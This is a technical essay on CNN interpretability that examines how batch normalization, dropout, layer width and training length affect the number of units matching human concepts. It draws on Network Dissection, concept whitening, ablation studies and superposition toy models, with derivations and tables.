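The larger gap in deeper layers could mean that the axes matter more there. It could also arise because deeper layers usually carry more information about the classes, so losing that information would reduce accuracy more. Comparing the matching networks only with the avoiding networks also doesn't show whether the former did better than normal or the latter did worse. Including networks trained on classification alone would help distinguish these possibilities.

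A more decisive experiment would push a layer's units away from the reference axes while holding constant a similarity measure that ignores rotation. Any loss of accuracy would then be harder to attribute to missing information. The loss might be small, because Brown and colleagues' results suggest that a network kept away from one good basis could often find another.

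## Batch normalization and dropout

Many vision networks use batch normalization or dropout during training. Like the ReLU and the Adam optimizer, both techniques act on each unit separately. Batch normalization rescales individual units and dropout switches them off, so both treat the unit axes differently from rotated ones. Yet most measurements on image classifiers link batch normalization to less specialised units, and dropout has the same effect on the layer whose units it switches off.

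### Variants of one AlexNet

In their 2017 study, Bau and colleagues used an AlexNet trained on Places205 as a baseline and varied one aspect of training at a time. They trained three more networks from new random starting weights, another without the dropout that AlexNet normally uses in its fully connected layers, and another with batch normalization in every convolutional layer.

| Change to the baseline | Accuracy | Concept detectors |
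|---|---|---|
| New random starting weights (three networks) | about 50.0% each | similar numbers, both in total and unique |
| No dropout in the fully connected layers | 49.2% | more texture detectors, fewer object detectors |
| Batch normalization in all convolutional layers | 50.5% | clearly fewer |

The number of unique detectors varied little across the restarted networks, so an unlucky start probably doesn't explain the drop under batch normalization. But Bau and colleagues trained only one network for each of the other two changes, so the subtler shift from object to texture detectors is less certain. Similar counts also don't imply similar concepts, since two networks could each have 60 unique detectors but share only a few concepts.

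The network with batch normalization was the most accurate of the set, and Bau and colleagues took this as a warning against judging a network by accuracy alone. Other researchers soon treated the drop in detectors as established. For example, *Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs* (2021) cites it and undoes part of the normalization before comparing units.

### What batch normalization does to each unit

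Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced the technique to speed up training. For each channel k, it subtracts the channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by a learned number γ and adds another learned number β:

x̂ₖ = (xₖ − mean(xₖ)) / √var(xₖ)

yₖ = γₖ · x̂ₖ + βₖ

Batch normalization subtracts a channel's mean from each of its values and divides the result by the channel's standard deviation. A value of 7 in a channel with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 becomes 2, as does a value of 700 in a channel with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 200. This step comes just before the activation function. In a convolutional layer, the mean and standard deviation are calculated over all positions of all images in the current batch, the small group of images that the network processes together in one training step.

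After training, batch normalization uses a fixed mean and variance, so it only multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another. The convolution before it can include both constants in its own weights and bias, so an AlexNet without batch normalization could have exactly the same units as one with it. Batch normalization can therefore affect concept detectors only by changing which weights training reaches.

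### Does batch normalization free the axes to rotate?

Bau and colleagues suggested that detectors may be lost because batch normalization "whitens" the activations, which lets a network easily rotate its axes during training. This might have a similar effect to the random rotation that removed 80% of the unique detectors from conv5.

Whitening a layer means transforming its channels so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two are correlated. Batch normalization standardizes the mean and variance but leaves the correlations in place. Ioffe and Szegedy chose this because full whitening takes a lot of computation and a batch usually has too few images to estimate the correlations between all the channels.

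The difference determines whether the axes can rotate freely. Suppose two channels have a correlation of 0.8 after batch normalization, and we rotate them by 45 degrees.

| Activations | Variance along the first axis | Variance along the second axis | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-normalized, unit axes | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Batch-normalized, rotated axes | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Whitened, any axes | 1 | 1 | 0 |

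Unlike batch-normalized activations, whitened activations have the same variance in every direction, so they stay white when rotated. If a network rotated these two channels, batch normalization would stretch the second three times as much as the first to make their variances equal, which would distort the distances between images. Batch normalization is therefore another step that depends on the unit axes.

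Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, found that many channels in a late layer of a ResNet18 were still fairly strongly correlated after batch normalization. Even true whitening would not make the choice of axes completely arbitrary, because a ReLU follows. Godfrey and colleagues proved that reorderings and positive rescalings of the units are the only invertible linear changes before a ReLU that a linear map after it can undo.

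The whitening explanation is therefore wrong as stated, although the drop in detectors it was meant to explain may be real. A direct test would use *Decorrelated Batch Normalization* (2018), which adds the missing decorrelation step. If whitening reduces the number of detectors, this method should leave fewer of them than ordinary batch normalization does.

Batch normalization doesn't prevent concept detectors from forming. ResNets use it throughout, and the ResNet in the 2017 study had more unique detectors than AlexNet. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of batch normalization, since the ResNet is also much deeper and has more units in its last convolutional layer.

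### Concept whitening

Chen and colleagues replaced one batch normalization layer with a method they called concept whitening, which whitens the activations and rotates them to align selected concepts with selected axes. A designer can choose the rotation because if a matrix W whitens a layer, QᵀW also whitens it for any rotation Q.

The designer supplies a set of example images for each concept. In most training steps, the network learns its classification task while Q stays fixed. Every 20 batches, a separate step updates Q to maximize the average activation of concept j's examples along axis j. The update keeps Q orthogonal, so it can't raise the activation by stretching an axis.

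For their tests, Chen and colleagues took networks already trained on Places365, replaced one batch normalization layer and trained for one more epoch (a single pass through the data). They drew the concepts from 80 object categories, such as "person" and "airplane", in the image collection MS COCO. Accuracy hardly changed:

| Network | Accuracy with batch normalization | Accuracy with concept whitening |
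|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| ResNet50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

These figures average five runs with three randomly chosen concepts each. The small losses contrast with the results for the Myrtle CNNs, where a random rotation before the ReLU did lasting damage. Those experiments kept the layers up to the rotation frozen, whereas Chen and colleagues let the whole network adapt.

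They also compared how similar the activations were for images of different concepts with how similar they were for images of the same concept. In a ResNet18 with seven concepts, the ratio of the first to the second was 0.94 with batch normalization, so the concepts pointed in almost the same direction, and 0.35 with concept whitening. Training the batch-normalized network to classify the seven concepts along seven of its axes lowered the ratio only to 0.85. A layer can therefore contain enough information to tell concepts apart without storing them along separate directions.

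The purity score measures how well activation along a concept's axis separates images of that concept from images of the other 79 categories. For most of the 14 concepts tested, the new axis scored higher than the best single unit of an ordinary network. These scores come from whole cropped images, so they are not comparable with Network Dissection's pixel-level scores.

Concept whitening is a partial fix at most. It aligns only concepts that someone has chosen in advance and supplied example images for, and the tests aligned between three and seven axes at a time in layers with many more channels. In early layers, the images that activated the "airplane" axis most strongly showed white or grey objects on a blue background, because a network's second layer can't yet recognise an airplane. Chen and colleagues also note that full decorrelation may be too strict, since concepts such as "airplane"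 and "sky" occur together, and they suggest allowing groups of correlated units for related concepts. *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification* (2023) extends the method to account for such relations.

### Batch normalization and class selectivity

If whitening doesn't explain the missing detectors, the effect of batch normalization on individual units needs a closer look. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, trained an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, four times with batch normalization and four times without it. For each unit, they compared the average response to its preferred class, μ_max, with the average response to all other classes, μ_rest:

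class selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Without batch normalization, many units were highly selective. With it, class selectivity was substantially lower. At the same time, mutual information, which measures how much a unit's response reveals about the class of an image, was higher. An example with ten equally common classes shows how both can happen:

| Unit | Class selectivity | Mutual information with the class |
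|---|---|---|
| Responds to one class and never to the other nine | 1 | 0.47 bits |
| Responds to five classes and never to the other five | 0.38 | 1 bit |

A unit that responds to five of ten classes is much less selective than a unit that responds to one, but more informative, because it always halves the number of possible classes. The one-class unit usually only rules out that class. Batch normalization appears to move networks towards units that respond to several classes.

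A unit can match a concept closely and still have low class selectivity. A perfect tree detector, for example, might respond in half of all scene categories, which would make its class selectivity only about 0.33. Morcos and colleagues note that they did not measure selectivity for features smaller than a class, so their finding agrees in direction with the drop in concept detectors but doesn't confirm it.

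In a test of how much networks depend on single units, more and more units were switched off at random. Networks with batch normalization kept their accuracy for longer than networks without it, which suggests that they spread information more widely.

A possible cause is the noise that batch normalization adds during training. Because the mean comes from the current batch, a unit's normalized value for an image depends partly on the other images in the batch. According to the analysis in *Towards Understanding Regularization in Batch Normalization* (2018), this noise discourages reliance on a single neuron and pushes neurons towards equal magnitude. The derivation covers a single layer and assumes independent neurons, so it is only a rough guide to AlexNet.

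According to the same analysis, the effect is inversely proportional to batch size. With the 2017 study's batches of 256 images, a channel's mean fluctuates by at most about a sixteenth of its standard deviation. This disturbance is small, though it acts throughout training. If this noise were the main cause, training the same AlexNet with larger batches should bring back some of the missing detectors.

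### Removing units one at a time

Morcos and colleagues found that highly selective units were no more important to a network than other units. In their CIFAR-10 networks, removing a selective unit did less harm on average than removing an unselective one, mostly because of the early layers. They concluded that studying selective units might be misleading.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, argued that a unit's importance depends on how one measures the harm from removing it. They removed one unit at a time from AlexNet and ResNet18 by setting its weights and bias to zero, then measured accuracy on held-out images, both overall and for each class. In an AlexNet trained on Places365, unit 115 of conv5 responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage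 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. For more than half of the conv5 units, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. With 365 classes, a large loss in one or two barely affects the average.

The largest loss among 365 classes is a noisy statistic, because some class will do badly by chance. If removing a unit randomly changed the result for eight of a class's 200 test images, the typical net change would be 1.4 points, and the worst of the 365 classes would lose about 4. Random changes of this size can't explain the losses above 10 points seen for more than half the units.

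In the more important control, Zhou and colleagues removed a single random direction from a layer by rotating the layer at random, setting one coordinate to zero, and rotating back. Single units were more important to particular classes than random directions were, both in conv5 of AlexNet and in the last group of layers of ResNet18. Because ResNet18 uses batch normalization, this is further evidence that batch normalization does not work like a random rotation, which would make the unit axes no more specialised than random ones.

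Random directions are a weak baseline here, as in the rotation experiment on concept detectors. Units could easily matter more than random directions even if each class depends on several units, and this layer does appear to work that way. When Zhou and colleagues removed the units most important to a class, accuracy on that class fell by about 28% after the first five and by more than 40% after the first ten, while removing random units did almost nothing.

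When the single-unit test was repeated on networks trained differently, batch normalization in all five convolutional layers left accuracy about the same but reduced the largest class losses in every layer. This again suggests that class information is spread over more units.

### Dropout on the last convolutional layer

In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) presented dropout as a way to prevent overfitting, in which a network fits its training images closely but does badly on new ones. At each training step, dropout sets each unit in the layer to zero with probability p, so the rest of the network can't rely on any single unit.

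Zhou and colleagues added dropout with p = 0.5 to the channels of conv5, in addition to the usual dropout in the fully connected layers fc6 and fc7. Accuracy fell by 2%. Removing single units then reduced class accuracy much less throughout conv5, and Network Dissection found far fewer interpretable units there.

The smaller class losses are partly to be expected, because dropout trains a network to work with half of its conv5 channels missing. Such a network should cope with losing just one channel, whatever the remaining units represent. The Network Dissection result avoids this problem because it measures what each unit responds to without removing any units.

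Morcos and colleagues proposed that a network can adapt to dropout by copying the information in one unit to several others, and that it needs only enough copies to survive the dropout rate it was trained with. They tested this on networks with two hidden layers that read handwritten digits, using dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. The networks trained to memorise random labels kept their training accuracy when the share of removed units stayed below the dropout rate, but lost it quickly above that rate.

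That experiment measured robustness to removal. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* cites the Morcos study for the claim that dropout reduces selectivity, but the study's selectivity result concerns batch normalization.

### Why dropout spreads a concept over several units

A short derivation shows why copying pays. Suppose a later unit reads a layer through a weighted sum, Σ wᵢxᵢ, and training minimises the squared difference between this sum and a target y. Dropout sets each xᵢ to zero with probability p and otherwise divides it by 1 − p, which keeps its average the same. In effect, each xᵢ is multiplied by a random factor with mean 1 and variance

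1/(1 − p) − 1 = p/(1 − p)

The factors for different units are independent, so their variances add up. Averaged over the random choices, the squared error is

(y − Σ wᵢxᵢ)² + p/(1 − p) · Σ wᵢ²xᵢ²

The first term is the ordinary error without dropout. The second is an extra penalty, and averaging it over the training images gives

penalty = p/(1 − p) · Σ wᵢ² E[xᵢ²]

where E[xᵢ²] is the average of the squared activation of unit i.

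Suppose the readout should equal a concept signal s, scaled so that E[s²] = 1. The layer can store s in one unit with weight 1, or s/√k in each of k units with weight 1/√k. The readout is s in both cases.

| Units carrying the concept | Activation of each | Weight of each | Sum of squared weights | Penalty at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | s/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 16 | s/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/16 |
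| k | s/√k | 1/√k | 1 | 1/k |

Moving from the first row to the last only rotates the layer. The ordinary error and the sum of squared weights, which weight decay penalises, stay the same, but the dropout penalty shrinks as 1/k. Dropout therefore breaks the symmetry between rotated versions of a layer and gives it a privileged basis in Elhage and colleagues' strict sense. But the penalty is highest along the unit axes, so this privileged basis discourages units from aligning with concepts.

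The network can't reduce the penalty by making an activation ten times larger and its weight ten times smaller, because their product wᵢxᵢ stays the same. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016) identifies this insensitivity to rescaling as a major difference from weight decay.

The formula is exact only for squared error, but classifiers usually train on a logistic loss. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) found that a similar quadratic penalty gave results close to real dropout in logistic regression. However, *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (2014) proves that under logistic loss, dropout's penalty stays bounded as a single weight grows, while the quadratic penalty grows without limit. The 1/k rule is therefore a good guide to the direction of the effect in a classifier but may overstate its size.

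### Copies or mixtures

The 1/k saving assumes that k units are available to carry one concept, but a real layer has to store many. Suppose a layer holds r equally strong, uncorrelated concepts in n units, and a later unit reads each concept. At p = 0.5, the total penalty is r if every concept has its own unit and r²/n if the concepts are spread evenly over all the units. With 256 units, spreading lowers the penalty from 50 to about 10 for 50 concepts but makes no difference for 256 concepts. The pressure to spread is therefore strongest when a layer has more units than concepts.

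A layer can spread concepts across its units by copying or mixing them, and the two have very different effects on concept detectors. With four units for dogs and cars, the layer could use two units for each, or every unit could respond to a mixture of both. The total penalty is 1 in both cases. Copies are still good detectors, because Network Dissection ignores the scale of a unit's activations. Copying would leave room for fewer concepts and so lower the number of unique detectors, but most units would still match a concept. Mixing would lower both the number of unique detectors and the number of units that match a concept.

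There is some evidence for both copying and mixing. For linear networks with one hidden layer, *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* (2018) proves that dropout tends to equalise the size of the weights into and out of all hidden units, which either copies or mixtures can achieve. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, found that the input weights of hidden neurons tended to settle on a few separate directions, so groups of neurons respond to nearly the same thing. This looks like copying. In conv5, however, dropout greatly reduced the number of interpretable units. Copying alone would not do this, so mixing probably played a part.

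### Toy models in which dropout aligns features

Two experiments on very small networks found that dropout can also have the opposite effect and align features with units. Both used the model in which Elhage and colleagues found the pentagon. It has a ReLU at its output but none on its hidden units, so without dropout it has no preferred hidden axes.

The forum post *dropout can create a privileged basis in the relu output* reports training many two-unit versions of this model, with each feature present 20% of the time. Without dropout, the learned features pointed in all directions equally often. At low dropout rates the features avoided the unit axes, and at rates above about 50% they lined up with the axes. The effect was much weaker, or absent, when features were present most of the time.

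The penalty derived above can't explain this reversal. Changing the dropout rate changes only the factor p/(1 − p), so the penalty gets stronger or weaker but always favours the same arrangement. The cause is probably something the derivation leaves out, such as the ReLU at the output.

Another post, *superposition and dropout*, describes a two-unit model with five features and a dropout rate of 40%. The model stored at most four features, in opposite pairs along the unit axes, whereas it had stored all five in the pentagon. Its reconstructions were also worse. At a dropout rate of 15%, both effects were milder.

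The post suggests that dropout reduces superposition because a feature spread over more units is less likely to keep all of them. At dropout rate p, a feature that uses n units keeps them all with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 40%, this is 60% for one unit but only 13% for four. The calculation is correct, but the argument omits how much of the signal is lost. Dropout removes a one-unit feature completely or not at all, but it usually removes only part of a four-unit feature's signal. A linear readout trained on squared error does better with frequent small losses than with less frequent complete ones, so dropout's penalty favours spreading features over more units.

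These models also have more features than units, so there are no spare units for features to spread into. It is unclear whether a trained conv5 is closer to this case or to the one with spare units. The number of interpretable units fell with 50% dropout, which suggests that spreading had the stronger effect there, but this result comes from one dropout rate in one architecture.

### Where dropout acts

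The penalty contains only the activations of units that dropout can switch off. Dropout in fc6 and fc7 therefore creates no direct pressure to spread concepts across conv5 units, so a standard AlexNet can keep a concept in a single conv5 unit without incurring this penalty. Dropout on conv5 does create that pressure. It also removes whole channels, so when a concept appears in several parts of an image, dropping its channel removes the detections at all of them.

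The results from conv4 fit this account. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to conv5, the largest class losses from removing single units increased in conv4, where dropout did not act. They interpreted this as compensation, with class information becoming more concentrated in conv4. Knowing only that a network was trained with dropout is therefore not enough to predict the number of concept detectors in a layer, because the effect depends on which units dropout switches off.

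The derivation does not explain why Bau and colleagues found fewer object detectors in conv5 after removing dropout from the fully connected layers. Any such effect would have to be indirect. For example, dropout might make fc6 use more of conv5's channels, or it might favour general features such as objects by reducing overfitting. Repeating the comparison with several random initializations would show whether the difference is larger than chance variation.

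## Network width

A layer's width is the number of units it contains. Dropout can spread a concept over several units only if the layer is wide enough to have spare units. But greater width could also help concepts align with single units, because fewer features have to share a unit. In the experiments on AlexNet, wider layers had more concept detectors, though it is less clear that each unit matched a concept better.

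### Widening AlexNet

Bau and colleagues tested width in a preliminary experiment on an AlexNet trained on Places365. They removed the fully connected layers, tripled conv5 from 256 to 768 units, and added global average pooling, which reduces each unit's activation map to its average. A single weight matrix then turned the 768 averages into scores for the 365 scene categories. Zhou and colleagues later studied a network in which conv2, conv3 and conv4 were also three times as wide.

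| Network | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 | After conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AlexNet | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 | max pooling, three fully connected layers |
| Wide conv5 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 768 | average pooling, one weight matrix |
| Wide conv2 to conv5 | 768 | 1,152 | 1,152 | 768 | average pooling, one weight matrix |

Widening the layers barely changed accuracy. The network with only conv5 widened was about 0.5 points less accurate than the standard AlexNet, and the network with all four layers widened was about 0.5 points more accurate. But the 768-unit conv5 had many more unique detectors, and more of its units counted as detectors. Widening all four layers increased the number of unique detectors throughout the convolutional layers. Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, did not significantly increase the number of concepts.

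### What changed besides width

The comparison between 256 and 768 units does not isolate the effect of width, because the wider network also has a single matrix of about 280,000 weights in place of the three fully connected layers of a standard AlexNet, which contain about 56 million. The fully connected layers can combine conv5's outputs nonlinearly, for example by treating a bed differently when the picture contains several others. Without them, the network has to classify the scene from a weighted sum of the conv5 units' average activations, which might push conv5 towards object detectors at any width. Removing these layers also removed their dropout, and Bau and colleagues had found fewer object detectors without that dropout.

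The new pooling step could matter too. Max pooling favours the unit axes because it treats each unit separately. Average pooling doesn't, because averaging rotated activation maps gives the same result as rotating the averages, and the next weight matrix can undo the rotation. Symmetry therefore gives no reason to expect more detectors from average pooling. But a unit that is active across a whole object has a higher average than one that responds equally strongly to a single spot on it. If training favoured such units, they would overlap more with the labelled pixels and pass the IoU cut-off more easily.

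A 256-unit network with the same pooling would separate these effects from the effect of width. Without one, the fairest comparison is among the networks with 768, 1,024 and 2,048 units, where the layers after conv5 presumably stayed the same. The count hardly rose across these three widths. The gains in conv2, conv3 and conv4 are harder to attribute to pooling, since each of these layers still feeds another convolutional layer.

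### Counting concepts or dividing by units

The number of unique detectors says how many concepts a layer covers. Zhou and colleagues also report the ratio of unique detectors to units, which corrects for the size of the layer. The two can rank the same layers differently, as in this invented example:

| Layer | Units | Units that are detectors | Unique detectors | Unique detectors per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
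| Narrow | 256 | 100 | 60 | 23% |
| Wide | 768 | 300 | 90 | 12% |

The wide layer detects 50% more distinct concepts than the narrow one, but its ratio of distinct concepts to units is half as high. In both layers, 39% of units are detectors. The ratio is lower in the wide layer only because more of its units detect the same concepts as other units.

Zhou and colleagues rank ResNet first by the number of unique detectors in the last convolutional layer, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, but VGG comes first by the ratio of unique detectors to units. That layer has 2,048 units in ResNet-152 and 512 in VGG-16, so ResNet-152 would need four times as many unique detectors to reach the same ratio.

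*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* reports that about a quarter of Broden's concepts, roughly 300, match at least one unit in ResNet. That is about 15 matched concepts per 100 units, given ResNet's 2,048 units. A 512-unit layer would reach the same ratio with about 75 matched concepts. Up to 37 ResNet units match "airplane" alone.

Zhou and colleagues prefer the count because it better reflects the diversity of concepts in a layer. The count is a reasonable measure of what a layer covers, but it can mislead about whether a design makes units align with concepts. The share of units that are detectors is more useful than either measure for judging that alignment.

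Width doesn't fully explain how networks rank by number of unique detectors. DenseNet-161 has slightly more units in its last layer than ResNet-152 but fewer unique detectors. VGG-16 has more unique detectors than GoogLeNet, although GoogLeNet's late layers are wider. These networks also differ in depth and in how their layers connect, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one property.

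### More units, more chances

A wider layer can cover more concepts even if its units are no better than those of a narrow layer. Suppose there are 200 concepts that an AlexNet could plausibly detect, and each unit independently has a 0.2% chance of matching any given one. The chance that at least one of n units matches a particular concept is 1 − 0.998ⁿ, which gives these expected counts:

| Units | Expected unique detectors | Per unit |
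|---|---|---|
| 256 | 80 | 31% |
| 768 | 157 | 20% |
| 1,024 | 174 | 17% |
| 2,048 | 197 | 10% |

The count nearly doubles when the layer grows from 256 to 768 units, then rises by only a quarter from 768 to 2,048. This roughly resembles the AlexNet results, even though every unit in this model has a 40% chance of being a detector at every width. The numbers are invented and real units are not independent, but the example shows that the count can rise and then level off without width improving individual units.

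Ecologists face the same problem when they compare the number of species in samples of different sizes. They draw random subsets of the larger sample, each the size of the smaller one, and count the species in each. For AlexNet, this would mean repeatedly picking 256 of the 768 units at random and counting their unique detectors. If the average were higher than the count in a 256-unit layer with the same pooling, the wide layer's units would match a greater variety of concepts than the same number of units in the narrow layer.

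### Why the count stopped rising

Bau and colleagues suggest that the plateau may occur because AlexNet has a limited capacity to separate the factors that make up an image, or because only a limited number of separate concepts help to classify scenes. The limit may also come from Broden's labels.

Even ResNet matches only about a quarter of Broden's labels, so the label set as a whole was not exhausted. But the extra AlexNet units may respond to patterns that Broden doesn't label or labels only coarsely, and the count would not include them. Having people judge the units of a 2,048-unit layer, as they did for the standard conv5, would show whether the labels limited the count.

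If AlexNet's capacity limited the number of concepts its units detected, a stronger architecture with equally many units should detect more on the same task. ResNet-152 has 2,048 units in its last layer and was also tested on Places365, so its concept count can be compared directly with that of the 2,048-unit AlexNet. A higher count in ResNet-152 would suggest that neither the task nor the labels had limited AlexNet's count.

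Testing the limited-need explanation requires changing the task. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) did this in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, using small CIFAR-100 classifiers built on ready-made image features. Halfway through training, they split each unit into several that each read a different part of the input, and removed enough weights to keep the number of nonzero weights the same. This improved accuracy, but the gain shrank as the original network became wider. Much more of the gain remained when they increased the number of classes along with the width.

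Extra units therefore helped more when the task demanded more features, which supports the limited-need explanation. The support is indirect because Kong and colleagues measured accuracy, not the number of human concepts. The theorem on shared axes depends on the task in a similar way, since its guaranteed share of matching units, m/d, shrinks when a layer widens but the task stays the same.

The explanations can also be true at the same time. A scene classifier might gain little from more than a few hundred features, many of which have no label in Broden. The flat accuracy is consistent with this, but also with a network limited by its depth.

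### What superposition predicts

If units are polysemantic because of superposition, adding units should reduce the overlap between features and give more features their own unit.

The width a layer needs to represent its features depends on how later layers read them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, compares two kinds of decoder in theoretical models. A single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a width nearly proportional to the square of the number active at once, whereas a method that searches for the fewest features that explain the activations can succeed with a width proportional to that number. A network's next layer starts with a linear map, so interference between features may remain a problem at widths where the search method would work. But these results concern only whether features can be recovered, which is possible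 even when they don't align with single units.

Kong and colleagues tested the prediction on a logical task with known features. The input had 32 on-off values in eight groups of four, and the network had to detect whether all four values in at least one group were on. A network with eight hidden units reached 78.7% accuracy. Splitting them into 16 at random, with the same number of nonzero weights, raised accuracy to 88.7%. Splitting them so that the inputs in each group stayed together raised it to 99.4%. The units then had more specialised weights.

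In the image classifiers, the units' weight vectors also became less similar. Networks with the same number of units and nonzero weights usually did worse if the split units read overlapping inputs, so both separating the inputs and adding units mattered. Ordinary widening, as in AlexNet, doesn't impose this separation.

In large image classifiers, the evidence suggests that adding units makes each one less likely to mix several concepts, but also leads more units to represent the same concept. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, analysed units just before the output layer of networks trained on ImageNet. They collected the image patches that activated each unit most, then measured how similar the patches were in meaning using CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space. They scored a unit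 as polysemantic if its patches formed several distinct groups, and a layer as redundant if many of its units were similar.

ResNet18, with 512 units in that layer, was more polysemantic, while ResNet101, with 2,048, was more redundant. Models with more units per layer and higher accuracy tended to match the expected concepts better. This is consistent with superposition, but the study did not vary width alone, since ResNet101 is also much deeper than ResNet18. Redundancy also explains how a wide layer can have purer units but still a low ratio of unique detectors.

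### Larger models in tests with people

If larger models need less superposition, people should find their units easier to understand. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), using 767 units from nine models that ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. As in Colin and colleagues' experiments, participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and images that activated it least, then chose which of two new images would activate it more.

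People were right about 80% of the time for every model, and no model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the smallest and oldest. The most relevant comparison for width is between ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50, and the wider network had no practical advantage. However, the usual WideResNet-50 doubles only the inner layers of each block and keeps the same number of units in the outer layers, so it is a milder test of width than tripling whole layers.

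The study drew units at random, so it measured the quality of a typical unit, not how many concepts a layer covers. A wider network could have many more interpretable units in total and still get the same average score. The 2023 result doesn't contradict the higher counts in the wide AlexNets, but it is evidence against the idea that larger networks generally have clearer units.

The test was also easy, because the new images were among those that activated each unit most or least. In a follow-up on two ResNet-50s, one of them trained with image captions, Zimmermann and colleagues used images from the 99th percentile instead, and performance dropped sharply. People had understood what activated the units most, but they understood little about how the units responded to other images.

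A later control experiment weakens comparisons between architectures. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, people took the same test, but the images meant to explain each unit came from the middle of its activation range and carried almost no information about it. People should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32, probably because the contrasting images helped them rule out the wrong answer. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 led ViT-B/32 by 83% to 80%. Subtracting the control scores puts ViT-B/32 ahead, by about 27 points to 23. The control did not include WideResNet-50, so whether its control score would differ from ResNet-50's is unknown.

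### Newer measurements

Human tests are too expensive to run on most networks. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a program that chooses between the two new images by their similarity to the examples. Its scores correlated with human scores at 0.80 for individual units, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data allows. The paper then used the program to score more than 70 million units in 835 vision models.

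Wider layers had higher scores. To compare different architectures, Zimmermann and colleagues expressed each layer's width relative to the rest of its network and sorted the layers into five groups by width. The group averages of width and score had a correlation of 0.94 for convolutional and linear layers and 0.41 for batch normalization layers. Averaging hides the variation between layers, so these figures overstate how well width predicts any one layer's score. Depth is a likely confound, since later layers tend to be wider and also scored higher in most of the network. The researchers treat the result as a hint that adding width could help more than adding layers.

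However, larger models did not score better overall. GoogLeNet again ranked first, and more accurate models tended to have lower scores. A layer's relative width may therefore matter within a network, even though a bigger network doesn't make a typical unit clearer.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* offers a cleaner comparison for vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B have the same number of layers, but their residual streams have 384 and 768 units. Both were trained to classify images from labels. The study tested directions found by sparse autoencoders instead of single units, because single units often mix concepts. A sparse autoencoder decomposes a layer's activations into more directions than the layer has units, with only a few active at once. Participants saw what activated a direction and clicked where they expected it to be active in a new image.

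| Measure | ViT-S (384 units) | ViT-B (768 units) |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the feature in a new image (chance = 50) | 80.3 | 86 |
| Agreement between people's descriptions | 0.493 | 0.519 |
| Fit between descriptions and images | 0.274 | 0.273 |

People located features more accurately in the wider model and agreed slightly more on what they were, but their descriptions fitted the images no better. Four other models with 768 units, trained in different ways, scored between 71 and 79.7 on locating features, all below the narrower ViT-S. Doubling the width therefore made less difference than some changes in training. The comparison also can't show whether width helps concepts align with single units, because a wider layer could contain clearer directions that don't line up with single units.

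## Training duration

Every count of concept detectors so far comes from a network that had finished training. An untrained AlexNet has learned no concepts, so its detectors must form during training. If their number keeps rising throughout training, a comparison between two networks will favour the one that trained longer. Following single units through training also gives a different kind of evidence on whether units are the right axes for describing a layer.

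### Snapshots of one AlexNet

Bau and colleagues saved copies of their baseline AlexNet at many points in its training on Places205 and ran Network Dissection on conv5 of each copy. The baseline stops at 300,000 iterations (weight updates), but they kept training and saving copies up to 2.4 million. In the longer version of the study, Zhou and colleagues extended this to 3 million. One epoch takes about 9,400 iterations, since Places205 has 2.4 million images and each batch has 256.

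| Iteration | Epochs | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2,446 | 0.26 | one unit already matches snowy mountains |
| about 10,000 | 1.1 | object and part detectors begin to appear |
| 300,000 | 32 | the baseline network stops training |
| 2,400,000 | 256 | the 2017 snapshots end |
| 3,000,000 | 320 | the snapshots in the longer version end |

Object and part detectors began to appear after about one pass through the photographs, a thirtieth of the way through the baseline's training.

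In a trained AlexNet, the early layers contain mostly colour and texture detectors, while conv5 has many more object and part detectors. Bau and colleagues found no sign that conv5 units follow the same sequence during training, becoming texture or material detectors before they become object or part detectors. The kind of concept a unit matches seems to depend more on the depth of its layer than on how long it has trained. The evidence comes from a single network, though, and the count would miss a unit that responded only weakly to a texture early on, with an IoU below 0.04.

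### The count after 300,000 iterations

Bau and colleagues discuss only the early part of the curve in their text. In student slides from Cambridge titled *In Review of Network Dissection*, Dos Santos Ferreira (2025) summarizes the whole plot, saying that the number of unique detectors increases with training and is a good proxy for validation accuracy (accuracy on images held out from training). The slides give no figure for gains after 300,000 iterations, so they are weak evidence of a late rise.

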